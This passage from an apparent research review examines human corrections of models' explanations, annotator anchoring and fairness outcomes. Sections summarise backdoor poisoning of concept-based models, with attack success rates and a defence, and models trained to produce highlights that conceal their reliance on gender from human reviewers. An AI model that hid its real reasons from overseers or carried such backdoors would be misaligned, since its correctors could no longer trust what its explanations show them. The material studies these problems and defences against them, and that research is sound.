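Although participants could see the graphs, their combined model was less even on most of these measures. Taka and colleagues write that gender parity stayed above 0.8, but this is true only of the unweighted version. The small changes are weak evidence, because the test set contained 1,000 applications and a 0.7-point drop in accuracy is seven decisions. The fall in age parity, from 0.68 to 0.53, is harder to dismiss.

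In the models retrained on a single participant's feedback, parity for age fell by only 6% to 7% on average, compared with 23% in the combined model with weights. Participants' feedback seems to have shifted the combined model in the same direction instead of averaging out, and that model also used far more feedback. The software showed everyone the applications in the same order, so many participants judged the same ones.

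Whether the participants were mistaken depends on the standard of fairness. Before the task, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged. Only the second view matches the graphs on the screen. To test the first, the researchers measured how often a decision stayed the same when they changed the applicant's gender, marital status or age. On that measure, the combined models were about as good as the original, and slightly better for marital status. In the separate models, one measure of group fairness for age, parity, got worse while another, based on error rates, improved.

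The two studies used different training data and started from different levels of fairness, so we can't tell from them whether the graphs helped or hindered. Neither study retrained a model on random feedback for comparison. In experiments by Shrestha and colleagues, random marks worked as well as human ones, so a change of one or two per cent in a fairness measure is weak evidence that the model learned what its users meant.

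### Real corrections beside simulated ones

The largest accuracy gain in these studies was 7 points, for the religion classifier on web pages. With simulated masks, the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 20 points on the digits and 31 on the clothes. Human error accounts for only part of this difference. The grey squares had greatly reduced the uncorrected networks' accuracy, so there was a lot to recover, whereas most of what the review classifier had learned was sound. The simulated annotator also marked every training image, while Nakao and colleagues' participants adjusted fewer than four applications each.

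To isolate the effect of human error, researchers have to train the same model once on users' feedback and once on an oracle's. Raghavan, Madani and Jones, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, found that feedback on individual features has significant potential if an oracle points out the most predictive ones. Wu and colleagues describe a later comparison in which ordinary users, instead of an oracle, told a text classifier which words went with which category. The users' feedback helped less than the oracle's, and some training methods did worse with it than methods that didn't use it.

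The biographies of surgeons and nurses allow a rougher comparison. The crowd's votes reduced FPED by about two thirds as much as the strict rule did, and FNED by three quarters as much, which is respectable for untrained people looking at word clouds. On abusive posts, though, the crowd's votes increased both measures, so a fixed correction for human error would not make simulated results realistic.

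Real corrections have also done less harm on average than the worst simulated ones. Accuracy or F1 typically fell by one to three points, whereas one method lost 37 points when trained on arbitrary masks. But these averages mostly come from combining many people's feedback, and in many interactive systems a single user corrects the model. Of the 230 people who changed Nakao and colleagues' loan model, half chose weights that lowered foreigners' acceptance rate relative to that of citizens.

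## Worst-case and malicious corrections

Experiments with human or simulated mistakes can't show how much harm the worst possible mistakes would do. Theorists have worked this out for discriminative feature feedback, a simplified form of interactive learning in which the software justifies a prediction by pointing to an example it has already seen.

### A teacher who names the difference

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) illustrates the protocol with animals. The software labels a new photograph "zebra" and gives an earlier photograph of a zebra as its reason. The new photograph shows a horse, so the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the horse from the zebra, in this case its lack of stripes. When the software's label is right, the teacher gives no feedback.

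Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced the protocol in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* and studied a teacher who never makes a mistake. They assumed the examples fall into *m* groups, such as land mammals or bony fish. All examples in a group have the same label, and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. For example, "lives in water" separates the group containing seahorses from the group containing horses, even though some mammals in other groups live in water.

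Their software keeps a list of rules, with at most one per group. Each rule lists the features an animal must have, and each mistake adds one feature to a rule. No rule has more than *m* features, because each of the other groups can cause only one addition. The software therefore makes at most *m*² mistakes, however many features the teacher can choose from. In a test on 101 animals with 21 features, it made 14 mistakes before it settled on its final rules. A program played the teacher and picked the separating features at random.

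### A teacher who is sometimes wrong

The 2018 software never removes a feature from a rule, so one bad answer does lasting damage. If the teacher had said that the horse differs from the zebra because it is standing on grass, the rule for zebras would exclude every zebra on grass.

In 2020, Dasgupta and Sabato let the teacher make arbitrary errors on up to *k* examples, which they call exceptions. These might be animals like the penguin and the platypus, which don't fit simple rules. They proved that keeping the original software and treating every exception as correct, with extra groups to accommodate it, can turn a single group into more groups than there are features. They also proved that the worst-case number of mistakes must grow with the square of the number of groups, so the guarantee becomes useless when there are many features.

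Their own method adds a feature to a rule only after several examples have called for it, and deletes rules that grow too long. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler method with a better guarantee. It accepts every feature immediately but deletes any rule that reaches *m* features. A sound rule has at most *m* − 1, so a rule that reaches *m* must contain a bad feature or come from an exception. The software creates at most *m* + *k* rules in total and deletes at most *k* of them. A rule that survives accounts for at most *m* − 1 mistakes, and a deleted one for *m*, so the total is at most

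$$
(m+k)(m-1) + k = m(m-1) + mk .
$$

Each exception can therefore add up to *m* mistakes. Sabato also proved a bound for problems in which every group has its own label. The label then shows which rule needs repair, so the software can remove a feature that wrongly excludes an example. The expected number of mistakes is at most 2*m*(*m* − 1) + 6*k*, so each exception adds at most six, however many groups there are.

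The table applies the three guarantees to a problem with ten groups. The 2020 column assumes all the exceptions could involve the same wrong feature.

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato | Sabato, one label per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 90 | 180 |
| 5 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 50 | 30,660 | 590 | 480 |

These are upper limits, and a typical session could go much better. Sabato also improved the guarantee for exceptions that occur randomly at a steady rate. The earlier limit on the software's long-run error rate was roughly *m*² times the exception rate. With ten groups and 1% exceptions, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. With Sabato's method, the error rate approaches 1%.

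### What one faulty round can cost

Bar Oz and colleagues dropped the assumption about groups. In their version, a teacher is any fixed way of labelling the examples and choosing a separating feature for each pair with different labels. Suppose the best possible software makes at most *d* mistakes with a faultless teacher. They prove that if the label or the feature is faulty in up to *k* rounds, software can keep its mistakes to

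$$
(k+1)d + k .
$$

In the proof, the software runs the best method for a faultless teacher and counts its mistakes. If the count reaches *d* + 1, at least one round since the last start must have been faulty, so the software discards everything it has learned and restarts. Every discarded run contains at least one of the *k* faulty rounds, so there are at most *k* such runs, which together make at most *k*(*d* + 1) mistakes. The last run makes at most *d*. For *d* = 10 and *k* = 5, the total is at most 55 + 10 = 65.

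In one of their examples, each item is an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one secret position. The software predicts 0 until it makes a mistake. The teacher then names the position, and the software makes no more mistakes. If the teacher falsely names position 7, the software's next mistake shows that this was false and triggers a restart. After a third mistake, the teacher names the true position. The total of three mistakes matches the formula for *d* = 1 and *k* = 1. With labels alone, an opponent who chooses the sequences can force a mistake in every round forever.

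No method can do much better on every problem than throwing everything away. Bar Oz and colleagues constructed problems in which any software can be forced to make at least (*k* + 1)*d* − *k* − 2 mistakes on average, or 53 in the example with *d* = 10 and *k* = 5. They used secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a secret into parts so that any *d* parts reveal it but *d* − 1 parts reveal nothing about it. Similarly, two points determine the slope of a straight line, but one point reveals nothing about it.

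In these problems, the features the teacher names are parts of a secret, and the software can combine parts only if it got them by pointing to the same earlier example. A hostile teacher gives some of those examples false labels. The parts the software gets by pointing to a falsely labeled example are useless, but it can't detect this until it has made *d* mistakes.

The same result implies that, for *d* = 10, a teacher who gives faulty feedback in about one in 40 rounds can keep the software wrong in more than a fifth of all rounds, however long the session lasts.

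### Wrong features and wrong labels

Wrong labels are cheaper in the worst case. In ordinary online learning, the software predicts one label at a time and then sees the right one. If *d* mistakes suffice when every label is correct, the best possible limit with *k* wrong labels is

$$
k + \Theta\!\left(\sqrt{kd} + d\right),
$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". As *k* grows, each additional wrong label costs little more than one mistake. In the secret-sharing problems with *d* = 10, each additional faulty round costs at least nine.

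This supports the worry of Teso and colleagues that errors in explanations can do more damage than errors in labels. Feature feedback can still be the better choice, because *d* may be much smaller to begin with. In the problem with the secret position, five faulty rounds raise the limit from one mistake to 11, whereas labels alone give no limit.

Faulty feedback causes many more mistakes in some problems than in others, even when the problems are equally hard with a faultless teacher. If the named feature only identifies the new example ("this is photograph 212"), it adds nothing to the label, and a faulty round causes no more mistakes than a wrong label would. In the problems with groups, *d* is of the order of *m*², and a faulty round causes up to *m* mistakes, or about √*d*. In the secret-sharing problems, it causes about *d* mistakes.

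Bar Oz and colleagues leave open what determines how much harm bad corrections do. It plausibly depends on how many answers the software has to combine before it can check any of them. In the problems with groups, an overlong rule reveals a bad feature, while in the secret-sharing problems the software can't detect anything wrong until it has collected all *d* parts.

These guarantees don't transfer directly to explanatory interactive learning. The teacher in this protocol responds only to wrong labels, so a digit classifier that used the grey square and got every answer right would never get feedback about the square. A restart also depends on detecting mistakes, and a shortcut that still gives correct labels doesn't cause any.

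### Poisoned concept annotations

Researchers have tested deliberate attacks on concept bottleneck models, which learn from human annotations of named concepts. Random errors in these annotations at least cause damage that any developer who tested the model would notice. When Park and colleagues flipped 40% of the concept labels in a collection of bird photographs, accuracy at naming the species fell from 74.3% to 4.0%.

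An attacker would prefer damage that ordinary tests miss. A backdoor can cause such damage because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears, then gives the answer the attacker wants. In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors whose pattern consists of concept values. They changed the label and some of the concepts in 5% of the training records in a collection of bird photographs and another of animal photographs. They used a basic attack and a stronger version that chose the concepts more carefully. The last two columns of the table show how often the pattern produced the attacker's answer.

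| Data and attack | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, basic | 81.7% | 78.0% | 44.7% | 11.6% |
| Birds, stronger | 81.7% | 78.7% | 89.7% | 17.2% |
| Animals, basic | 90.5% | 87.9% | 48.2% | 13.7% |
| Animals, stronger | 90.5% | 88.3% | 63.8% | 9.2% |

Accuracy on normal images fell by only two to four points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. In the bird data, the pattern used 20 of 116 concepts, so the attack changed less than 1% of all the concept values. In a project where 20 annotators share the work equally, each would supply 5% of the records. However, a single annotator would not normally know how the concepts relate to the labels across the whole dataset, and the stronger attack used that knowledge. The attacker must also get the pattern into the concepts when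 the model makes a prediction, which is easier if the system lets users edit concepts.

The defence, called ConceptGuard, sorts the concepts into groups with similar wording, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. The idea is that a pattern spread over several groups loses much of its force, because no classifier sees all of it. Lai and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change as long as the number of concepts in the attacker's pattern is at most

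$$
\frac{N_1 - N_2}{2},
$$

where *N*₁ is the number of votes for the winning answer and *N*₂ the number for the runner-up, plus one if the runner-up would win a tie. They used four classifiers for the birds and six for the animals, so even a unanimous vote guarantees safety against at most two or three altered concepts. The attacks they tested altered 20 and 17. The drop in attack success is real, but the proof doesn't cover it.

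How well the defence works also depends on the number of groups. With four groups instead of six, the basic attack on the animal data succeeded 48.8% of the time, about the same as with no defence. With five, the stronger attack succeeded 67.5% of the time, more often than with no defence. A developer who doesn't know about an attack can't test which number of groups works against it. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more computing power and that related concepts may not have similar wording.

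Other defences deal with changes made after training. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses smoothing, which tests a prediction under many random flips of the concepts. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, flipping up to a set number of concepts provably can't change the smoothed prediction. This guarantee does not help if the model learned from poisoned annotations, because it would hold for a wrong answer too.

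*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compares ten designs on six properties, including robustness to small changes in the image or the concepts. It describes only two designs as robust to such changes, and none as having all six properties.

### Explanations that hide the wrong reason

An attacker can also manipulate what the corrector sees, rather than the corrections themselves, so that even a careful person confirms a wrong reason. The attacker could be whoever builds or supplies the model, or someone who can tamper with its inputs.

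*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested whether manipulated highlights could mislead three graduate students. The students read short biographies that a model had labelled as describing a surgeon or another kind of physician, with the words that supposedly mattered most highlighted. With the original highlights, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With highlights from a model trained to avoid highlighting gendered words, they put the figure at 0%, although this model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). The sample was very small, but the students agreed with one another almost perfectly.

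Like an honest correction, the training behind this deception rewards the model for an explanation that leaves out a particular feature, without directly checking whether the model has stopped using it. A well-meaning corrector may therefore end up with a model that still partly relies on the wrong feature even though its explanation no longer shows it, as Friedrich and colleagues' tests with the grey square suggest.

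Named concepts can be manipulated in the same way. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) shows that imperceptible changes to an image can alter the concepts a model displays without changing its prediction. A radiologist could see a false list of findings beside a correct diagnosis and spend time correcting concepts that the model would have got right on the original image. The paper also proposes training the model on manipulated images as a defence.

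An explanation can mislead even when it is true. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, and a single decision usually has several such explanations. For example, a rejected loan applicant might have succeeded with a higher income, or with a different nationality. A lender who shows only the income explanation hides the one a corrector would object to. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that being able to choose among explanations makes it easy to leave out sensitive attributes.

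"Fairwashing" is the practice of making an unfair model look fair. When explanations come from a simpler model that approximates the real one, one possible check is whether the simpler model matches the real one much less closely for some groups of people than for others. A large difference may indicate fairwashing but doesn't prove deception, because every simplified model is wrong somewhere. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a result showing that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so there is probably no efficient test that works in every case, though particular cases may still be easy to detect.

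To catch a manipulated explanation, correctors would need another source of information, such as a test that changes an applicant's nationality and checks whether the decision changes.

### Attacks on explanatory interactive learning itself

In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues called for research into how adversarial attacks affect explanatory interactive learning. The question still seems to be open. Friedrich and colleagues later tested arbitrary masks, but those masks avoided the object, and a hostile person would mark the object.

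The closest evidence is Ross and colleagues' experiment with coloured grids, in which marks on 5% of the images switched the network from one valid rule to another. Those marks had a harmless purpose, but the penalty works the same way whatever the motive. A hostile corrector could probably steer a model away from good evidence with a similar number of marks, at least while a shortcut still gives the right answers.

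Such an attack could be harder to catch than wrong labels. Projects often check annotators by giving them some examples with known labels, but a hostile corrector can label all of those correctly. Accuracy on held-out images would also stay high if those images contain the same shortcut. To expose the attack, a project would need examples with known wrong reasons as well as known labels, or test images in which the shortcut no longer works.

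## How seeing explanations changes annotators' labels, trust and workload

Even careful, well-meaning annotators can pass a model's mistakes back to it. In explainable active learning, annotators see the model's prediction and an explanation before they label each example the model selects. Their labels usually shift towards the prediction, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Explanations don't reliably reduce anchoring, and they may increase it for some people.

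Anchoring is a particular problem in active learning because annotators are asked to label the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. Suppose a model gives a 52% probability that a customer earns more than $80,000 a year, and the annotator accepts this prediction without much thought. The software then retrains the model as if the answer were certain. The model will give the same prediction a higher probability next time, even though the annotator added no new information.

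### Teaching a model to predict incomes

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of asking for labels. They recruited 36 crowd workers to train a model to predict whether people in a US census survey earned more than $80,000. Twelve workers saw only a person's profile, including age, education and occupation, and gave a label. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was correct. The last 12 saw the prediction and an explanation, which they also rated.

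The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The explanation was a bar chart showing the five features that contributed most to the total, plus the constant. The chart showed the model's actual calculation except for the smaller contributions, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for the results.

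Participants first practised on 20 profiles and saw the right answer after each one. Ghai and colleagues used the practice scores to measure task knowledge. Each participant then taught two versions of the model, in random order. The early version had been trained on only two labelled examples and was 50% to 55% accurate. The late version had also been trained on 200 correct labels supplied by the software. Participants labelled 20 profiles for each version. Each profile was the one with the model's least certain prediction, and the model was retrained after every answer.

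| Version and what annotators saw | Label accuracy | Agreement with the model | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Change in model accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: profile only | 66.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% | +13.7 |
| Early: prediction | 62.1% | 58.3% | 64.2% | +11.7 |
| Early: prediction and explanation | 63.3% | 62.9% | 64.0% | +11.8 |
| Late: profile only | 54.2% | 47.9% | 80.4% | +0.1 |
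| Late: prediction | 58.8% | 55.8% | 80.8% | +0.2 |
| Late: prediction and explanation | 55.0% | 60.0% | 80.3% | −0.2 |

The first group never saw the model's predictions, so their agreement rate shows how often people agree with the model on their own. With both versions, agreement was higher among people who saw the prediction and highest among those who also saw the explanation. Label accuracy did not follow this pattern. With the late version, it was close to chance in every group because the profiles the model was still uncertain about were also hard for people. Model accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

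Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing an explanation as well helped people with high task knowledge, judged by their performance in practice, to label more accurately, but made people with low task knowledge less accurate. The second group was also more likely to accept wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help most where people knew least. The result was probably the opposite because people who know what affects income can notice when an explanation gives a factor too much weight, while others see the explanation only as support for the prediction.

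### Trust, workload and satisfaction

After teaching each version, participants rated their trust in it, their mental workload and their satisfaction with the task, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Version and what annotators saw | Trust | Workload | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: profile only | 3.14 | 2.08 | 4.23 |
| Early: prediction | 3.83 | 2.71 | 3.69 |
| Early: prediction and explanation | 2.42 | 3.00 | 3.31 |
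| Late: profile only | 3.00 | 2.25 | 4.18 |
| Late: prediction | 2.71 | 2.67 | 3.63 |
| Late: prediction and explanation | 2.99 | 3.14 | 3.35 |

People who saw explanations trusted the early model less than the late one, which was about 16 points more accurate. Ghai and colleagues conclude that explanations calibrate trust. Explanations lowered trust in the early model but did not raise trust in the late model above the level among people who saw only profiles. Lower trust in an early model is still useful because it gives annotators a reason to keep teaching it.

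People who saw only profiles could not tell the two versions apart, so the prediction-only group is the fairer comparison. According to the table, that group trusted the worse model far more than the better one. The paper does not discuss this reversal, although it would be larger than the effect the paper highlights. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), a thesis reporting the same experiment, gives the same figure, 3.83. This figure may be a misprint for 2.83, which would fit the paper's statement that predictions alone did not calibrate trust.

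Participants with no experience of AI had unusually high trust in the model when they saw only profiles, and more moderate trust when they saw explanations. However, only 11 of the 36 participants said they knew nothing about AI, which is about four per group.

Explanations raised the workload significantly only for people with some experience of AI, who may have examined the charts more carefully. The group that saw predictions alone already showed roughly half to two thirds of the average increase, even though confirming an answer ought to be easier than producing one. Part of the extra work may have come from the form, because the groups that saw predictions could also comment on each one, and the explanation group had to rate the explanation as well.

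Satisfaction fell significantly with explanations only among people with a low "need for cognition", who reported little enjoyment of effortful thinking. These people may have found it unpleasant to check a bar chart 40 times. By contrast, users of Kulesza and colleagues' email sorter didn't report a heavier workload, perhaps because they could change the words they saw and watch the predictions improve.

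### What people wanted to correct

The 12 people who saw explanations could also describe the explanations' flaws in their own words. They left 258 comments on 480 predictions. About 45% of the comments had no information the researchers could use, such as those that just said "I agree". The other 142 fell into six categories.

| What the comment did | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a different weight | 81 | "marital status should be weighted somewhat less" |
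| Asked to remove, reverse or add a feature | 28 | "how is divorce a positive thing" |
| Compared or ranked features | 12 | "occupation should be ranked more positively than marital status" |
| Related features to each other | 10 | "hours per week not so important in farming, fishing" |
| Questioned how the features led to the decision | 6 | "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" |
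| Noted changes in the explanation | 5 | The weight for one job kept jumping back and forth |

Ghai and colleagues describe annotators' feedback on explanations as incremental, incomplete, imprecise and heterogeneous. People usually commented only on the feature that surprised them most. They said that a weight should go up or down but not by how much, and some returned to the same feature on one profile after another until it looked right. They also objected to different things and disagreed about whether the model should use characteristics such as gender.

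Most of these comments would not fit the correction methods that researchers usually test. The person who wanted marital status weighted "somewhat less" did not think it was irrelevant. Converting this comment into a feedback mask would mark marital status as something for the model to ignore, turning a reasonable opinion into a mistaken correction. In at most 28 of the 142 comments, about a fifth, people asked for changes like those that Teso and Kersting's counterexamples can make, and some of those requests were for a reversal or an addition instead of a removal.

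People who saw predictions without explanations mostly wrote about the person's job, while those who saw the chart wrote about a wider range of features. Only one comment asked for a feature that the chart didn't show. An explanation therefore gives people more to correct, but it also steers them towards the features it shows.

The comment that "literally all of the information" pointed to a high income came from a misunderstanding. The model's constant was strongly negative, because most people in the data earned less than $80,000, and it outweighed the positive bars. The explanation was faithful and the person had read most of it correctly, but a correction based on that reading would have been wrong.

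People rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong, so the ratings contained some information about whether the prediction was correct. People also tended to rate explanations higher when they wrongly rejected a prediction than when they rightly rejected one, although this difference was not statistically significant. Among the predictions that people accepted, the ratings did not separate right from wrong. The ratings could therefore help software spot wrong rejections but not the wrong acceptances that anchoring produces.

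The software retrained the model only on the labels and never used the ratings or comments, so the experiment can't show whether correcting the explanations would have offset the labeling errors that anchoring caused.

### What 12 people in a group can show

By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of 12 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The lack of a significant difference in model accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. In the late version, accuracy was 58.8% with predictions and 55.0% with explanations, a difference of nine labels out of the 240 each group gave per version.

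The significant results also need caution, because Ghai and colleagues ran many tests. For each of seven outcomes covering labels and experience, they tested whether the effect of the display depended on the version of the model, task knowledge, AI experience or need for cognition. Each of these factors involved two comparisons between groups, making 56 comparisons in total. About three would be significant by chance if there were no real effects. The paper reports seven significant results, most of them only just significant. Some are probably real, but the data can't show which.

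The researchers had predicted that explanations would calibrate trust and that people with a low need for cognition would like explanations less, so these two findings deserve more weight than the rest. The anchoring of people with low task knowledge was the opposite of the researchers' prediction and needs confirming in a larger study. The comments are good evidence that people want to give several kinds of feedback, but a dozen people are too few to show how common each kind is.

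Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale. In most of its successors, people review labels suggested by a language model. These studies have many more participants, but the model usually doesn't learn from the answers during the session, so they test anchoring better than teaching.

### Suggested labels without explanations

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a study in which 410 crowd workers chose labels for excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 without any reasons. These suggestions appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as highlighted answers on the form.

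The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Seeing the suggestions more than doubled people's agreement with the model, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. People who saw them felt more confident but spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for people who worked unaided. They also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference in time.

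Annotators may have accepted plausible labels that they would not have chosen themselves, or the suggestions may have reminded them of good labels they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 to consider. Because these excerpts have no indisputable right answers, the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the suggestions changed the results. Annotators who saw text suggestions found 19 excerpts in which people said they had based their decision about vaccination on data, while unaided annotators found four.

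The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed. A developer could overrate a model's explanations in the same way. If people mark the evidence in a text after seeing the model's highlights, their marks will probably resemble the highlights, and a high overlap will be weak evidence that the model uses good reasons.

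In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports, a task with right answers. The researchers presented the figures as AI suggestions but had written them themselves to control the errors. The study included no explanations and no group that worked without suggestions, so it measures how well people catch errors but not how much the suggestions influenced their answers.

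Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57%. Participants scored between 66% and 68%. They caught 82% of the figures with altered digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules about which emissions count. People evidently review suggestions much better when they can compare them with something on the screen than when they need to understand the subject.

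Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Correcting also takes more effort than confirming in explanatory interactive learning, where confirming a saliency map takes one click but correcting it means drawing a mask. People will probably skip some corrections to save effort. That may be tolerable if they also make fewer false corrections, because a model can usually recover more easily from randomly missed shortcuts than from a penalty on good evidence.

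Participants' attitudes to AI were more clearly linked to their performance than any of the features Beck and colleagues varied. Sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also raised more false alarms. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor showing three errors at the start made a meaningful difference. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants completed. They did not assign people to be sceptical, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

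An older experiment found annotators more independent. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of the suggestions they received and corrected many of the model's errors. Their acceptance rate hardly changed between rounds, from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. The researchers conclude that the students remained critical. The steady rate does suggest that the students weren't growing more complacent, but the suggestions could have influenced them just as much from the start.

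### Suggested labels with explanations

The closest successor to Ghai and colleagues' experiment used the same three conditions. Megagon Labs, a research company, describes a study presented in 2024 in which people labelled texts with no help, with a language model's label, or with its label and a written explanation. The two tasks were deciding how two sentences relate to each other and identifying a text's position on an issue.

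On the sentence task, people were most accurate when they saw both the model's label and its explanation. On the other task, the three conditions did not differ significantly. When the model was right, people were more accurate the more help they had. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation did not change the size of that drop.

Whether such help pays off therefore depends on how often the model is right about the cases people see. If *m* is that share, *g* is the accuracy that people gain from a right suggestion and *l* is the accuracy they lose to a wrong one, the overall change is

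$$
m\,g - (1-m)\,l .
$$

Suppose people gain ten points from right suggestions and lose ten to wrong ones. On average, they come out eight points ahead if the model is right 90% of the time, but gain nothing if it is right half the time. Active learning deliberately picks cases where the model is about as likely to be wrong as right, so suggestions help least on the cases people are asked to label. Megagon Labs' own system creates a similar problem, because it sends people the labels that another program rates as most likely to be wrong.

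Longer explanations seem to persuade people more. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowd workers whether short news extracts leaned left, right or neither. Each person judged three extracts unaided, then judged them again after seeing GPT-4's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation. The odds of changing the first answer were about three times as high with the longer explanation. For example, if 10% of answers changed with the short explanation, 25% would change with the long one.

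People also became more confident after seeing the model's output, whether or not its label matched the reference label. However, the reference label was only the publisher's usual leaning. Two trained researchers labelled the 60 extracts and agreed with the reference on 90% and 82% of them, so some of the model's supposedly misleading labels may have been defensible.

It is unclear from the study's design how much the explanations contributed. Nobody saw a label without an explanation, and nobody reread the extracts without the model's help, though rereading alone might have made people more confident. The model produced the short and long explanations in separate runs, and its labels differed between the runs for 8 of the 60 extracts. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their result as a comparison of two combinations of label and explanation, not as the effect of extra detail alone.

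Explanations can also make annotators agree with each other more. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people looked for undisclosed advertising in social media posts, some of them with explanations written by ChatGPT. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 15.65% higher with the explanations. This doesn't necessarily mean their labels were better, since people who read the same explanation may agree because it led them to the same conclusion. Most subgroups showed no clear bias, but people who labelled posts both with and without explanations agreed significantly more with the model's predictions when they had them.

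Written explanations don't seem to tire people the way the bar charts did. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators had to identify the moral arguments in social media posts about vaccination. All of them found this difficult to do alone and said that a language model's labels and explanations made it much easier and reduced their mental effort. This may be because a written explanation helps annotators interpret the post, while a bar chart gives them something else to interpret. Lower effort is not necessarily a good sign, since it can also come from checking less.

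### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Ghai and colleagues suggested that annotators could give their own judgment before seeing an explanation. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project that used this order to avoid anchoring. Annotators looked for clues about the writers of short texts in several languages, and saw the model's labels only afterwards. The labels therefore couldn't shape their first answers, but could still help correct oversights, because the model found some clues that people had missed, such as an Italian complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

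Asking annotators to answer before they see the model's answer, and again afterwards, records both of their answers, so a project can see who changed their mind and whether the change was an improvement. People can still replace a good answer with a bad one, as participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment were free to do. The same order could work for explanations. An annotator could mark the strokes of a 7 before seeing the model's saliency map, and the software could then compare the two. None of these experiments tested this or measured whether seeing an explanation changes which features people mark as wrong.

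## How the act of correcting changes trust in the model

Correcting a model seems to lower people's opinion of how well it has worked so far, but can raise their trust in its future performance. Neither effect appears in every study. All the experiments on this question only simulated learning from the corrections, so any change in trust came from the act of correcting, not from a better model.

### Watching a model learn

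The earliest evidence on trust in explanatory interactive learning comes from people who watched a model learn but did not correct it. Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep-learning course. The students saw a model learn to classify black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels. The correct rule was that both top corners had to be white. Each of three sessions showed five images with the model's predictions and the correct labels. The predictions were the same in every session, wrong for the first three images and right for the last two. Only the explanations, which highlighted two pixels, changed between sessions.

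| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations that became correct | Explanations that stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The rise from 35% to 65% represents five of the 17 students. The fall to 12% was justified because the highlighted pixels did not match the rule. Every student also went through all three sessions, so the contrast between sessions may have exaggerated the differences.

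Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study, showing each of 106 people only one kind of session, in which the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 30 images. People who saw wrong explanations trusted the model significantly less than the others did, even though its predictions were perfect by the end. Correct explanations did not raise trust significantly compared with no explanations. The larger study therefore supports the loss of trust found in the questionnaire better than the gain. Both studies concern the effect of seeing explanations, as does the work of Ghai and colleagues, who found that explanations lowered trust in a poor model.

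### Correcting boxes around faces

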